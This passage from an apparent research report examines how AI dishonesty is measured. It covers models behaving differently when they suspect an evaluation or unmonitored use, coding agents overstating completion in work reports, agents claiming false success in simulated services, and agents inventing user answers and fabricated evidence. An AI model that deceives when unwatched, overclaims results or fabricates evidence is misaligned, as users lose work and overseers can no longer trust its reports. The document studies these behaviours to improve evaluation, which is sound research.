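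In Apollo's Covert Rule Violation scenario, GPT-5 was more likely to act deceptively in runs where it mentioned an alignment test (a correlation of 0.27). Apollo attributes this to the model reasoning much more deeply about the ethical conflict in runs where it breaks the rule. More reasoning gives it more chances to mention the test, so the correlation doesn't show that recognizing the test caused the deception.

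However, Apollo's analysis does not rule out an effect. It sorts runs by whether the model mentioned being tested, and the model may have recognised some tests without saying so. If GPT-5 recognised a scenario as a test every time but mentioned it only occasionally, comparing the two groups would not show how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

Williams and colleagues had graders judge, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much reasoning about oversight influenced GPT-5.2's decisions. The average was 50.5 in scheming tests, 72.7 in reward-hacking tests, and 0.08 in real traffic. These averages include transcripts with no such reasoning, and dividing each one by the share of transcripts that contain it gives roughly 82 for scheming tests, 96 for reward-hacking tests, and 67 for real traffic. On this rough estimate, most of the gap between tests and real traffic comes from how often the model thought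 about oversight, and much less from how strongly the thought influenced it. The scores also depend on a grader's reading of the chain of thought, and they do not measure whether the influence made GPT-5.2 more or less honest.

Experiments that change only the cue give better evidence that the cue affects behaviour. As mentioned earlier, Fable 5.2's cheating dropped sharply when peralice added one line describing the task as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the cheating rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding benchmark that had exploitable flaws but was not built as a trap. The post tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5, although Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often on the tests designed to tempt models into cheating. If that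 is right, those tests make Fable 5.2 look more honest than it is.

Other models show the opposite bias. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. The correct objective and an incorrect one shifted results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning.

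This may partly explain why one added line had a strong effect on Fable 5.2. Telling a model that a benchmark "measures agent behaviour" gives it a clue about what the evaluator wants, whereas only saying that it is being tested does not. A model that recognises an honesty test might tell the truth because it thinks the grader rewards truthfulness, or lie because it thinks the grader rewards following instructions. Hsu and Arnesen studied safety decisions rather than honesty, so how much this affects lying is unknown. But their results are a good reason not to correct every adversarial score upwards on the assumption that models behave better in tests.

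Internal signs that a model recognizes a test are also inconclusive. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, then tried to restore its accuracy. Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt restored 83% of the lost accuracy, while pushing the model's internal activity along the direction their probes had found restored less than 5%. The probes may therefore have been detecting a signal that has little influence on what the model does.

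Evaluators can estimate how much recognizing their test affects a model's honesty by running each scenario in two or more versions that differ only in how artificial they look or in what they imply about the grader's aims. Recognition is less of a worry if the rate of dishonesty hardly changes between versions. If the rate changes a lot, a single score is hard to interpret, and the evaluator should report the rate for each version.

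### Why ordinary requests reduce the problem

Ordinary requests lack most of the cues that make tests easy to spot. GPT-5.2's detector flagged 5.12% of replayed conversations and 5.38% of real traffic, so *a*ₜ − *a*ᵤ is close to zero on that measure. Even a large effect of suspicion on honesty would then produce little bias. False alarms also happen in real use, so they are not a problem in themselves. For example, a model might become suspicious of a real student's homework question and answer it more carefully.

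Even when the averages match, the model may flag different conversations as possible tests. Small differences between a replay and the real product can reveal an evaluation, and the risk is greater for agents because the evaluator has to recreate the files and tools they rely on. An evaluator who writes realistic tasks from scratch may introduce other cues without noticing. So it is worth running a detector on any new set of requests alongside a sample of real ones, and reading its reasons as well as its verdicts.

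Counting how often a model writes that it might be in a test is likely to become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model's misconduct are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. A low count could then mean that the model detects no signs of a test, or that it has stopped writing them down.

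Real traffic also has a bias that more realism cannot remove. A model may behave well with real users because it believes the company is monitoring it. OpenAI warns that such a model could misbehave in a setting where data retention is sensitive, having concluded that nobody is likely to log its actions. Records from a monitored chatbot would accurately show that the model is honest there. But the same model could be dishonest at a different rate for a business that runs it with logging switched off, and the business would have no logs to check.

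## Finding dishonesty in records of real use

Evaluators can rarely read every conversation in a log of real use, so they have to choose which ones to read. They can search for signs of trouble, such as a complaint or a worsening mood, and read what led up to them. This finds clear cases quickly, and the user's reaction often provides evidence that the model's claim was false. Evaluators can also check a random sample of conversations. This is slower because much of the effort goes into checking honest replies, but unlike the search, evaluators can use it to estimate how common dishonesty is.

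### Searching where users react

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reasoning models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and to assess whether something ChatGPT did might have caused it. The conversations they found were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

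In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to carry out a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not work that way. The user waited for hours, asked it to go faster, and asked where the work was. ChatGPT then contradicted its earlier progress reports and admitted that it could not do what it had promised. The grader inferred from the contradictions that the reports were false. Those contradictions appeared only because the user kept asking, so someone grading the first promise alone would have had much less evidence.

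Many of the problems found this way are not dishonesty. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer. In another, it responded to an ambiguous request by writing a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the user lost data. The doubled rate applies to all kinds of rule-breaking, so it may not hold for dishonesty.

Even if violations are twice as common in conversations where mood worsens, searching only those conversations would also miss most violations. Suppose mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, the search would cover 100 violations and miss 950. The search is therefore a poor way to count violations, but a good way to discover kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for, which was OpenAI's purpose.

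Developers using coding agents react much more openly. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected coding sessions that developers had agreed to make public. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used such reactions to study 20,574 sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from chat histories developers had published on GitHub. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session and listed the breakdowns that the developer's own messages revealed. A second pass cut the 29,896 candidates to 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

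More than a third of the rejected candidates were allegations that an agent had not done something, when it might have done it outside the recorded chat. This error is likely in any search for false claims about work, because an incomplete log can make an honest agent look dishonest.

Inaccurate self-reporting, in which the agent misstates the status of its own work, appeared in 22.6% of the breakdowns. In one session, a developer asked an agent to check item by item that a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer tried the feature and immediately got an error because the database lacked a required column.

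Breakdowns of all kinds became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and confident completion more than honest reporting, a plausible explanation that they did not test. Command-line sessions also became more common, which may explain part of the growth, because self-reporting problems make up a larger share of breakdowns there (26.7%) than in code editors (20.4%). The share still rose within each setting, but neither increase was statistically significant.

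False reports can make up a growing share of breakdowns without becoming more frequent. Editor sessions had about 13 breakdowns per 100 user messages and command-line sessions about 5. Multiplying these rates by the share of breakdowns that were challenged false reports gives roughly 2.7 such reports per 100 messages in editors and 1.4 on the command line, so the command line has the larger share but the lower rate. Even this comparison is doubtful, because people tend to hand over larger tasks on the command line and watch less closely, so they may catch fewer false reports there.

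### Failures that users do not notice

A complaint requires three things to happen. The model has to say something dishonest, the user has to notice, and the user has to mention it. Leaving aside mistaken complaints,

complaint rate = *d* × *n* × *s*

where *d* is the rate of dishonest replies, *n* is the share of them that users notice, and *s* is the share of noticed cases that users mention in the conversation. A log gives the complaint rate, and the evaluator usually knows neither *n* nor *s*.

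Suppose one model is dishonest in 20 of every 1,000 replies, and users notice and mention half of those. Another is dishonest in 50 of every 1,000, but more convincingly, and users catch only one in ten. Per 1,000 replies, the log will contain ten complaints about the first model and five about the second, even though the second is dishonest more often. A fall in complaints after an update could likewise mean that the model has become more honest or that its false claims have become harder to spot. Fabrications that give users no cue to doubt them are the hardest for users to protect themselves against, and users are likely to notice and mention an especially small share of them.

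Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, estimated how often users don't complain when an AI fails. They took 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 labeled each conversation using reports of what happened at each turn, and marked 62,557 of them as having some kind of failure. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were plainly visible, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

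These percentages cover failures of every sort, including cases where the model misunderstood the question, so they don't directly measure dishonesty. But one of the most common types is a wrong answer that the model gives with complete confidence and the user accepts, often with invented details attached to real-sounding sources. Many users also had little chance to object, since 63% of the conversations ended after a single message and reply. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%, which is still too high for complaints to be a reliable count of failures.

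Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the WildChat prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10% for the new ones, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. The finding about visibility is less informative than the drop in failures, because each exchange was one turn long and no user saw the new replies.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can easily tell when code doesn't work and many of them are experts. Complaint counts would therefore make a model look worse at programming than at creative writing or general advice, even if it failed equally often at all of them. For the same reasons, coding logs are close to the best case for a search based on complaints, while medical or legal questions from laypeople are closer to the worst.

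### What agents misreport

User complaints cannot show how common false claims are, but they are an excellent way to find out what false claims look like. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) started with 1,221 cases that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept only those in which a user challenged a claim in a work report (the agent's account of what it did and what resulted) and the agent then admitted or corrected the problem. The admission helps to identify which claim was at fault, but rather than rely on it, the researchers compared each claim with the record of commands, file edits and test results. They were able to classify 339.

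| Category | Claims | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | Work called complete when part was missing (110); promised behaviour that fails under some conditions (71); a partial check treated as proof that a feature works (56) | The agent reports "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Wrong account of a check's result (21), of an action (13) or of a quantity (11) | The agent reports 14 pending items when there are ten |
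| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A cause stated as fact without evidence to isolate it (25); an incorrect rule about how a tool behaves (17) | The agent blames one audio component for silence that other parts could have caused |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Work or results credited to the wrong object (13), version (12) or source (3) | The agent calls a new release healthy on the basis of a check on the old one |

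Some claims belong to more than one category, so the counts add up to more than 339.

Most of these claims had some basis in real work, but the agent overstated what the result showed. In one case, an agent tested whether a plugin would start, using a stand-in for the program that loads it. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. When the user tried it in the real program, it hung. A grader who checked only whether the agent had run a test and passed it would have found nothing wrong with the report.

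The agent that reported "Done" had also passed 225 tests. The tests were evidence about whether the code worked, but not about where the agent had sent it. An evaluator therefore has to check each claim against the specific record that could support it, rather than rely on evidence that the task went well.

The category shares describe false claims that users caught and agents admitted. Users quickly discover that a feature described as finished does not work, but they may never notice a wrong explanation of a bug if the bug goes away. Overstated success may therefore make up less than 69.3% of all unfaithful claims. The researchers also excluded 56 claims that they could not settle from the records, which favours problems that leave clear evidence.

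### What a false report costs the user

Yang and colleagues tracked what happened after users challenged these claims. Fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and about 35 tool calls by the agent. The recorded time averaged 12.7 minutes, but half of the cases took under 5.6 minutes and a tenth took more than 32, so a few long repairs account for much of the average. This time includes only the agent's responses and tool runs. It does not measure the labour lost, because it excludes the gaps before each user message, when the user would have been reading, testing or doing something else.

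Some of the follow-up went into finishing the work rather than correcting the report. The agent that had sent its changes to the wrong place had to find the right place and resend them, and an accurate first report would not have changed that. An honest report would have spared the user from having to discover the problem, but it would not have eliminated all of the 4.3 turns.

A model also labelled 40.3% of users' messages in these exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 17.9% of messages from other SWE-chat sessions. Without the messages that first raised the problem, the figure was still 30.7%. The comparison does not separate the effect of a false report from the effect of the fault it concealed, which could also have annoyed users.

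All of this extra work comes from false claims that somebody caught. A false claim that nobody catches adds no turns, but it may do far more harm later if the user releases the code or another agent builds on it.

### Drawing reports at random

To estimate how often work reports contain such claims, Yang and colleagues had to switch from complaints to a random sample. They drew 500 SWE-chat sessions, excluding those they had used to develop their categories, and took one report from each where they could. They removed reports that were out of scope or whose scope they could not determine, which left 435. One researcher compared every report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%.

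A sample of 435 leaves some uncertainty due to chance. Wilson's formula for a proportion gives a 95% confidence interval of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 162/435, *n* = 435 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from 32.8% to 41.9%. The calculation assumes that every label is correct and that the reports are independent. Several reports may come from the same developer or project, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

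Yang and colleagues caution that the 37.24% describes their sample and should not be treated as the prevalence in all of SWE-chat. Because they took one report per session, a report from a long session with many reports was less likely to be selected than the only report in a short one. There may also be further problems in claims that the researchers could not settle or did not extract. These are reasons to be cautious about the exact number, but none of them makes it likely that unfaithful reports are rare in these sessions.

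Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what the records establish, so the figure is not a rate of lying or of false statements. An agent that announces a working feature after testing only part of it has made an unfaithful claim, even if the feature turns out to work. The researchers adopted this rule partly because they could not restore the original computers and projects, so they often could not check whether an unsupported claim was true.

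The rule also fits the idea that honesty means stating what one's own information supports. Someone reading a work report wants to know what the agent has established, so a lucky guess presented as a result misleads them. The researchers did not require a separate test for every statement. For example, they accepted one agent's claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the command had succeeded and normally creates that file.

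The rate of unfaithfulness also depends on whether one counts claims or reports. Of the 162 reports, 62 contained one unfaithful claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. The researchers tested FaithDetector, their automatic checker, on 2,356 claims with settled labels from 409 of the reports. Roughly one claim in seven was therefore unfaithful, or perhaps somewhat more. A user who reads whole reports will encounter an unfaithful claim more often, because each report makes several claims.

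The random sample also suggests how much a search for complaints would have missed. Tang and colleagues' data included 5,785 SWE-chat sessions. If the 1,221 cases that Yang and colleagues started from are all the inaccurate reports that the earlier search found there, it found one in at most 21% of sessions. Yet 37% of the randomly drawn reports had an unfaithful claim, with only one report checked per session. The definitions differ, so unnoticed claims do not account for the whole gap, but we would expect a gap in this direction if users miss many unfaithful claims.

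### How the rate moves with the definition and the users

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers much of the same ground without relying on complaints. Transluce, a research organisation, had Claude Opus 5 read 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and flag overselling, which Transluce defined as giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supported. Claude flagged overselling in 34.7% of sessions.

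Transluce's figure is close to Yang and colleagues', but it measures the share of sessions with a problem, while theirs measures the share of individual reports with one. A session can contain many reports, so under a single definition the session figure should be well above the report figure. It is slightly lower, so Transluce's judge must have been more lenient or used a narrower definition. The judge's instructions did exclude speculative remarks that would not change what a user does next, while Yang and colleagues count an unsupported technical explanation as unfaithful.

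Transluce also asked the judge to mark severe cases, in which the behaviour was blatant or had serious consequences, and only 1.8% of sessions qualified. In one example, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned product, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up a specific choice for each, saved them as the user's decisions and presented a summary to the user, who asked where the answers had come from. Most overselling was much milder, such as listing a menu link as verified when the agent could not open the page it was on.

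A headline could accurately give either 34.7% or 1.8% for the same sessions. The lower figure is closer to what most people mean by dishonesty, but it is not a rate of lying either, because the judge could rate a careless false statement as severe for its consequences, without evidence that the agent knew it was false.

The rate changed just as sharply between groups of users. In Transluce's own coding sessions, the same judge found overselling in 5.7% of 3,627 sessions and severe cases in 0.1%. Transluce's staff may set different tasks, give clearer instructions or use different models, and the comparison cannot separate these causes. A company that used the SWE-chat rate to predict its own could be wrong by a factor of six.

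The models also change. About three quarters of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce judged for overselling used Claude Opus 4.6, which several newer Claude models have since superseded. Transluce's overselling results range from 62.2% for Haiku 4.5 to 17.4% for Opus 4.7, but it warns against comparing models because developers use them for different tasks. Those two figures also come from only 37 and 46 sessions.

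### Factual errors in ordinary chat

Coding sessions leave records that a grader can check. For ordinary chats, graders usually check the model's factual claims against the web instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes doing this with prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access looked for errors in each response, and people who checked the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. The tested models could also browse the web. The table gives the results that OpenAI published in August 2025, which are now mainly of historical interest.

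| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The first column counts both minor and major errors, and the second counts only major ones. A slightly smaller share of o3's claims than GPT-4o's were wrong, but more of o3's responses contained a major error, probably in part because o3 made more claims per response.

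These rates measure inaccuracy, so an error copied from an unreliable web page counts the same as a fact the model invented. Invented facts are nearly always false, so if the grader catches most errors, the rates still give a rough upper limit on how often the model invents facts. OpenAI counted knowing fabrications in only about 0.3% of GPT-5.4's replies, but that figure is for a different model and uses a much narrower definition.

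OpenAI also measured sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, in a random sample of live replies. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common in GPT-5 without extended reasoning than in GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. These are relative changes and do not measure how often either model was sycophantic.

### Whose conversations are in the log

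A random sample represents only the log it comes from, and most logs that researchers can use include only conversations from people who consented. OpenAI's mood-based search used conversations only from users whose settings allow the company to improve its models with their data. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations with identifying details removed. SWE-chat contains records from developers who installed a logging tool and published the results, and Baumann and colleagues include only projects whose licences permit redistribution.

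People with something confidential to discuss are probably the least likely to agree to any of this. SWE-chat contains no private company code, and its users are early adopters. Researchers then remove more conversations. Potts and Sudhof, for example, excluded all non-English conversations and those that WildChat had marked as adversarial or sexually explicit.

Protecting privacy can also remove evidence. Baumann and colleagues strip names, email addresses, passwords and similar details from the text, and they do not collect the images that users attach. A grader therefore can't check an agent's description of an attached screenshot, or tell whether the agent made up an email address that has been removed.

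SWE-chat has another gap, unrelated to consent. The logging tool ties its records to saved changes in the code, so a session that a developer gives up on may leave no trace. Baumann and colleagues' ratings of how well sessions went average 73.2 out of 100, but they calculate that the average would fall to 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions were missing and each deserved a zero.

The same reasoning puts limits on the rate of unfaithful reports. If a fifth of sessions are missing from the log, the rate across all sessions could be as low as 29.8%, if none of the missing sessions contains an unfaithful report, or as high as 49.8%, if all of them do. That range is more than twice as wide as the confidence interval, and a larger sample from the same log would not narrow it.

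Companies that run the agents have far more records than are publicly available. SWE-chat holds almost 18,000 sessions, while *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of 13 million from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, for June 2026 alone. The paper studied the load on computer systems, not honesty, but a company could use records on that scale to examine uncommon tasks and rare failures that barely appear in the public data.

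Public logs have the advantage that outsiders can check the results. Tang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and Transluce all worked on SWE-chat sessions, and a sceptical reader can request access to the transcripts and see where their definitions differ. When a company publishes a rate from its private logs, readers usually have to trust both its choice of conversations and its grading.

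## Building realistic tasks whose outcome can be checked

A log of real use shows what a model said, but it often lacks the facts needed to tell whether it was true. Yang and colleagues, for example, could not settle 56 disputed claims because the records did not show what state the work was in. An evaluator can avoid this problem by building the environment as well as the task. The agent gets an everyday job, such as changing a flight booking, in a simulated system that records every event. When the agent stops, a program checks whether the system is in the state that a correct solution would produce. The evaluator then compares the result with what the agent told the user. If the agent said the task was complete but the check failed, the run is a false success.

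### False success in simulated services

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, made this comparison on two public benchmarks. In one of them, tau2-bench, an agent handles requests to an airline, a shop or a telecom company, and another model plays the customer. Advani collected 9,876 runs from eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents failed in 1,730 of them.

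A program then searched the last message of each failed run for claims of success, such as "successfully", and for admissions of failure, such as "I cannot". It labelled 616 of the failures (36%) as false successes and 753 (44%) as honest failures. The other 361 messages fitted both descriptions or neither. In one false success, an airline agent told a customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686 to their card, but the database had no record of it. People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

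False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but it tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

False successes accounted for 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently. Advani suggests that this check may discourage false claims, but treats this as a hypothesis because only one of the three settings allows the check and it produced just 15 false successes. If so, tests without such a check will overstate how often an agent falsely claims success in products whose customers can check its work.

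In AppWorld, the second benchmark, agents carry out tasks in simulated email, payment, shopping and music apps. At the end of each task, the agent writes either "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. In 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry (75.8%), the agent wrote "success".

That figure covers only two of the four agent designs in the data. The other two always recorded success when they finished, regardless of the outcome, so their entries were not real self-assessments. Advani also left out 3,120 runs that stopped without writing an entry. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old. The result is good evidence that false success occurs outside customer service, but weak evidence of how often it occurs with current agents.

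### Why graders miss it

Advani also tested whether a model could detect false successes by reading the run. Five models graded 295 tau2-bench runs under several sets of instructions. Advani measured how often a grader gave a randomly chosen false success a higher probability of failure than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing would give 50%, and the best result was 64%. Giving graders the full specification of the task, which the agent had not seen, did not raise the best result above 64%.

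The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 as grader, when Advani removed the closing message in which the agent described its success. With the message included, the grader's score fell to 58%.

Advani then compared the grades for false successes with those for honest failures. The agent had failed in both, so a grader that tracked outcomes would have rated them about equally. Every grader instead gave the honest failures a much higher probability of having failed, which rewarded agents for hiding the problem. Newer graders may do better, but an evaluator who can check the final state of the system has little reason to rely on a grader's reading of the run to determine whether the task succeeded.

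### Coding agents that report unfinished work as complete

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested newer models on much longer jobs. Each of its 69 tasks is a series of 5 to 15 programming requests, such as upgrading a Lua interpreter from one version of the language to the next. The agent has two to four hours for each request and starts from the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests determine whether each step passes.

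Each of nine models attempted every task four times. Claude Opus 5.5 then read the agents' final messages from a sample of 2,157 steps, without knowing which model had written them or whether the step had passed. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26%, it named a specific problem. It cited the time limit in 3% and gave no final report in 19%.

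Zeng and colleagues give separate figures for three of the models:

| Model | Steps that failed | Failed steps in which the agent named a gap | Steps that failed after the agent reported completion and named no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 68% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 52% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | At most 37% | 82% |

Opus 5.5 therefore reported completion without naming a gap in at most 32% of its failed steps, and Fable 5.1 in at most 48%. The last column shows how informative such a report is. A report from Opus 5.5 lowers the chance of failure from 43% to 26%, but one from Grok 4.7 lowers it only from 86% to 82%, so the user learns almost nothing from it.

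These rates do not measure how often agents make false statements. In eighteen of the tasks, the agent must make software faster, and a step fails if the new code does not beat a reference solution. In 88% of these failed steps, the code gave correct results but was too slow. An agent could truthfully report that it had produced working, faster code and still count as having failed.

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) used a simpler signal: whether the agent submits a fix at all. Four models each tried to fix 50 real bugs five times, making 1,000 runs. Another 750 runs tested whether extra instructions helped.

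| Model | Runs with a submitted fix | Runs in which the fix passed the tests | Bugs with five submitted fixes, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

Mehta calls the cases in the last column silent semantic failures, because every run looks finished and nothing warns the user. Submitting a fix implies that the agent thinks the fix works, but it is weaker evidence of dishonesty than explicitly claiming so. Not submitting a fix is also weak evidence of honesty. Mehta describes Gemini's failures as more honest, but on one bug Gemini repeated the same few commands until it ran out of steps, without ever telling anyone that it was stuck.

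### Sincere errors and invented evidence

An agent can report a false success because it believes the work is done, or because it has made up the evidence. Most of Mehta's silent failures look like sincere errors. Wrong fixes for the same bug were much more alike than fixes for different bugs, and some showed the same misunderstanding. For example, one bug report concerned an unwanted data conversion. The agent should have removed the conversion, but in all five runs Claude kept it and added a warning, and GPT-5 misread the report in the same way. Telling the agent to explain the bug or write a failing test first barely changed the share of fixes that passed.

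*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides further evidence that many false reports are sincere. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten agents chains of 20 programming requests and found that agents declared a request finished once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a mistake. The same models then reviewed finished code, half of it wrong, and judged it correctly only 53% of the time. Seven models accepted at least 77% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter, but rejected 41–58% of the correct code. A model that cannot tell that code is wrong is unlikely to be lying when it calls the code finished.

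But those reviewers did not see how the agent had produced the code, and an agent may have seen warning signs while working. Zeng and colleagues describe a run in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found that its program returned "not a number" where the documentation required zero. The model accepted the result because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. It may have believed that this reason was good enough, but an honest report would have included the discrepancy.

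One way to separate these cases is to judge a report only against what the agent could have known. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build other agents, checks final reports against the record of the run. Failing a hidden test does not count against a report, because the agent never saw the test. Nine reports made claims that the record did not support, and all nine said the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

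In one of the nine, Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, with every citation working, one round after a grader had told it that none of the citations matched. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both trial cases, although it had never run that version of the file. Neither report is a sincere error of the kind Mehta found, though carelessness could still explain the second.

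*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs in which seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 89 command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each of the 1,184 runs that failed, then two people independently checked the full record and settled the labels. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success and supported the claim with fake evidence.

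The labels also mark when each run went wrong. Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and had passed the point of no recovery by about step 12. In 84% of cases, fabrication began at or after that point, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to failure and not a cause of it.

That seems plausible, but their definition makes this result likely. They identified the point of no recovery in hindsight, as the point after which the agent never got back on course. An agent that invents a result and moves on will not get back on course, so the fabrication itself may have ended the chance of recovery. The timing therefore does not show that the agent knew it was stuck.

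### Failures, tasks and completion reports as denominators

The 26% is a share of failed runs, and it is easy to misread it as a share of all runs. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent fails 40% of its tasks and covers up 26% of those failures. Then

0.40 × 0.26 = 0.104

so 10.4% of all its tasks end in a fabricated success. The table applies the same calculation to three of the studies.

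| | Share that failed | Failures with a false claim of success | Share of all runs or steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 40% | 26% | 10.4% |
| Advani, tau2-bench | 17.5% | 35.6% | 6.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66.0% | 26% | 17% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 65% | 52% | 34% |

The rows count different things, since Zhao and colleagues count only runs with fake evidence, while Zeng and colleagues require only a report of completion that names no problem. Even so, the table shows how much the failure rate matters. Advani's agents made false claims in a larger share of their failures than Zhao's did, but in a much smaller share of all runs, because they failed less often.

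The ranking of two models can also depend on whether cover-ups are counted per failure or per task. For example, one model might fail 10% of its tasks and cover up half of those failures, while another fails 50% and covers up a fifth. The first covers up a larger share of its failures, but the second misleads its users on 10% of tasks, compared with 5% for the first.

A user who has just read that a task is complete needs yet another figure, the chance that the report is wrong. In Zeng and colleagues' study, agents reported completion without naming a problem in 52% of failed steps and 73% of passed ones. The chance that such a report came from a failed step is therefore

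(0.65 × 0.52) ÷ (0.65 × 0.52 + 0.35 × 0.73) = 0.57

The same study thus gives a rate of 52% if the denominator is failures, 34% if it is steps and 57% if it is completion reports. Yang and colleagues found a rate of 37% in real coding sessions, using all work reports as the denominator, including reports on work that succeeded.

### The Contact Searching Question test

Wu and colleagues designed a test in which the answer to each question follows from facts in the prompt, so it needs no simulated system. Each puzzle lists, in random order, who can contact whom among invented people, and asks whether one person can reach another. The answer is yes in a linked puzzle, where the facts form an unbroken chain between the two people, and no in a broken puzzle, where one link is missing. The model then gets a follow-up question about a stretch of the broken chain that includes the gap and is about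 half as long as the whole. Wu and colleagues tested 16 models on chains of 3 to 80 people, with 1,000 questions of each type at each length.

They calculate two scores. The deceptive intention score is

ρ = log √((*L* ÷ *B*) × (*L*′ ÷ *B*′))

where *L* and *B* are the shares of linked and broken puzzles that the model answers correctly. *L*′ and *B*′ are the same shares when the question asks whether one person *cannot* contact the other, which cancels out any general preference for saying yes or no. A positive score means that the model tends to claim connections that do not exist, and a negative score means that it tends to deny connections that do.

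The deceptive behaviour score is

δ = √(*d* × *d*′)

where *d* is the share of broken puzzles in which the model gets the long question wrong and the short follow-up right, and *d*′ is the same share for the reversed wording. Wu and colleagues treat high values of both ρ (in either direction) and δ as strong evidence that a model is deceiving on its own initiative. For most models, both scores rose as the chains got longer. For o4-mini, both stayed close to zero.

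A simpler explanation is that hard questions produce errors. A model might always get short chains right but lose track of long ones half the time, and then guess that the two people are connected. It would answer every long linked puzzle correctly but only half of the long broken ones, which gives ρ = log 2, or about 0.69, and δ = 0.5. Both scores would be high even though the model gave its best guess every time.

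The published results fit this explanation well. Scores were low on short chains and began to rise at shorter lengths for weaker models, at around 5 people for phi-4 and 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the correlation between the two scores, which Wu and colleagues argue points to deception, is built into the scores. When a model leans towards yes, each wrong answer to a broken puzzle raises ρ, and it also raises δ if the model gets the follow-up right.

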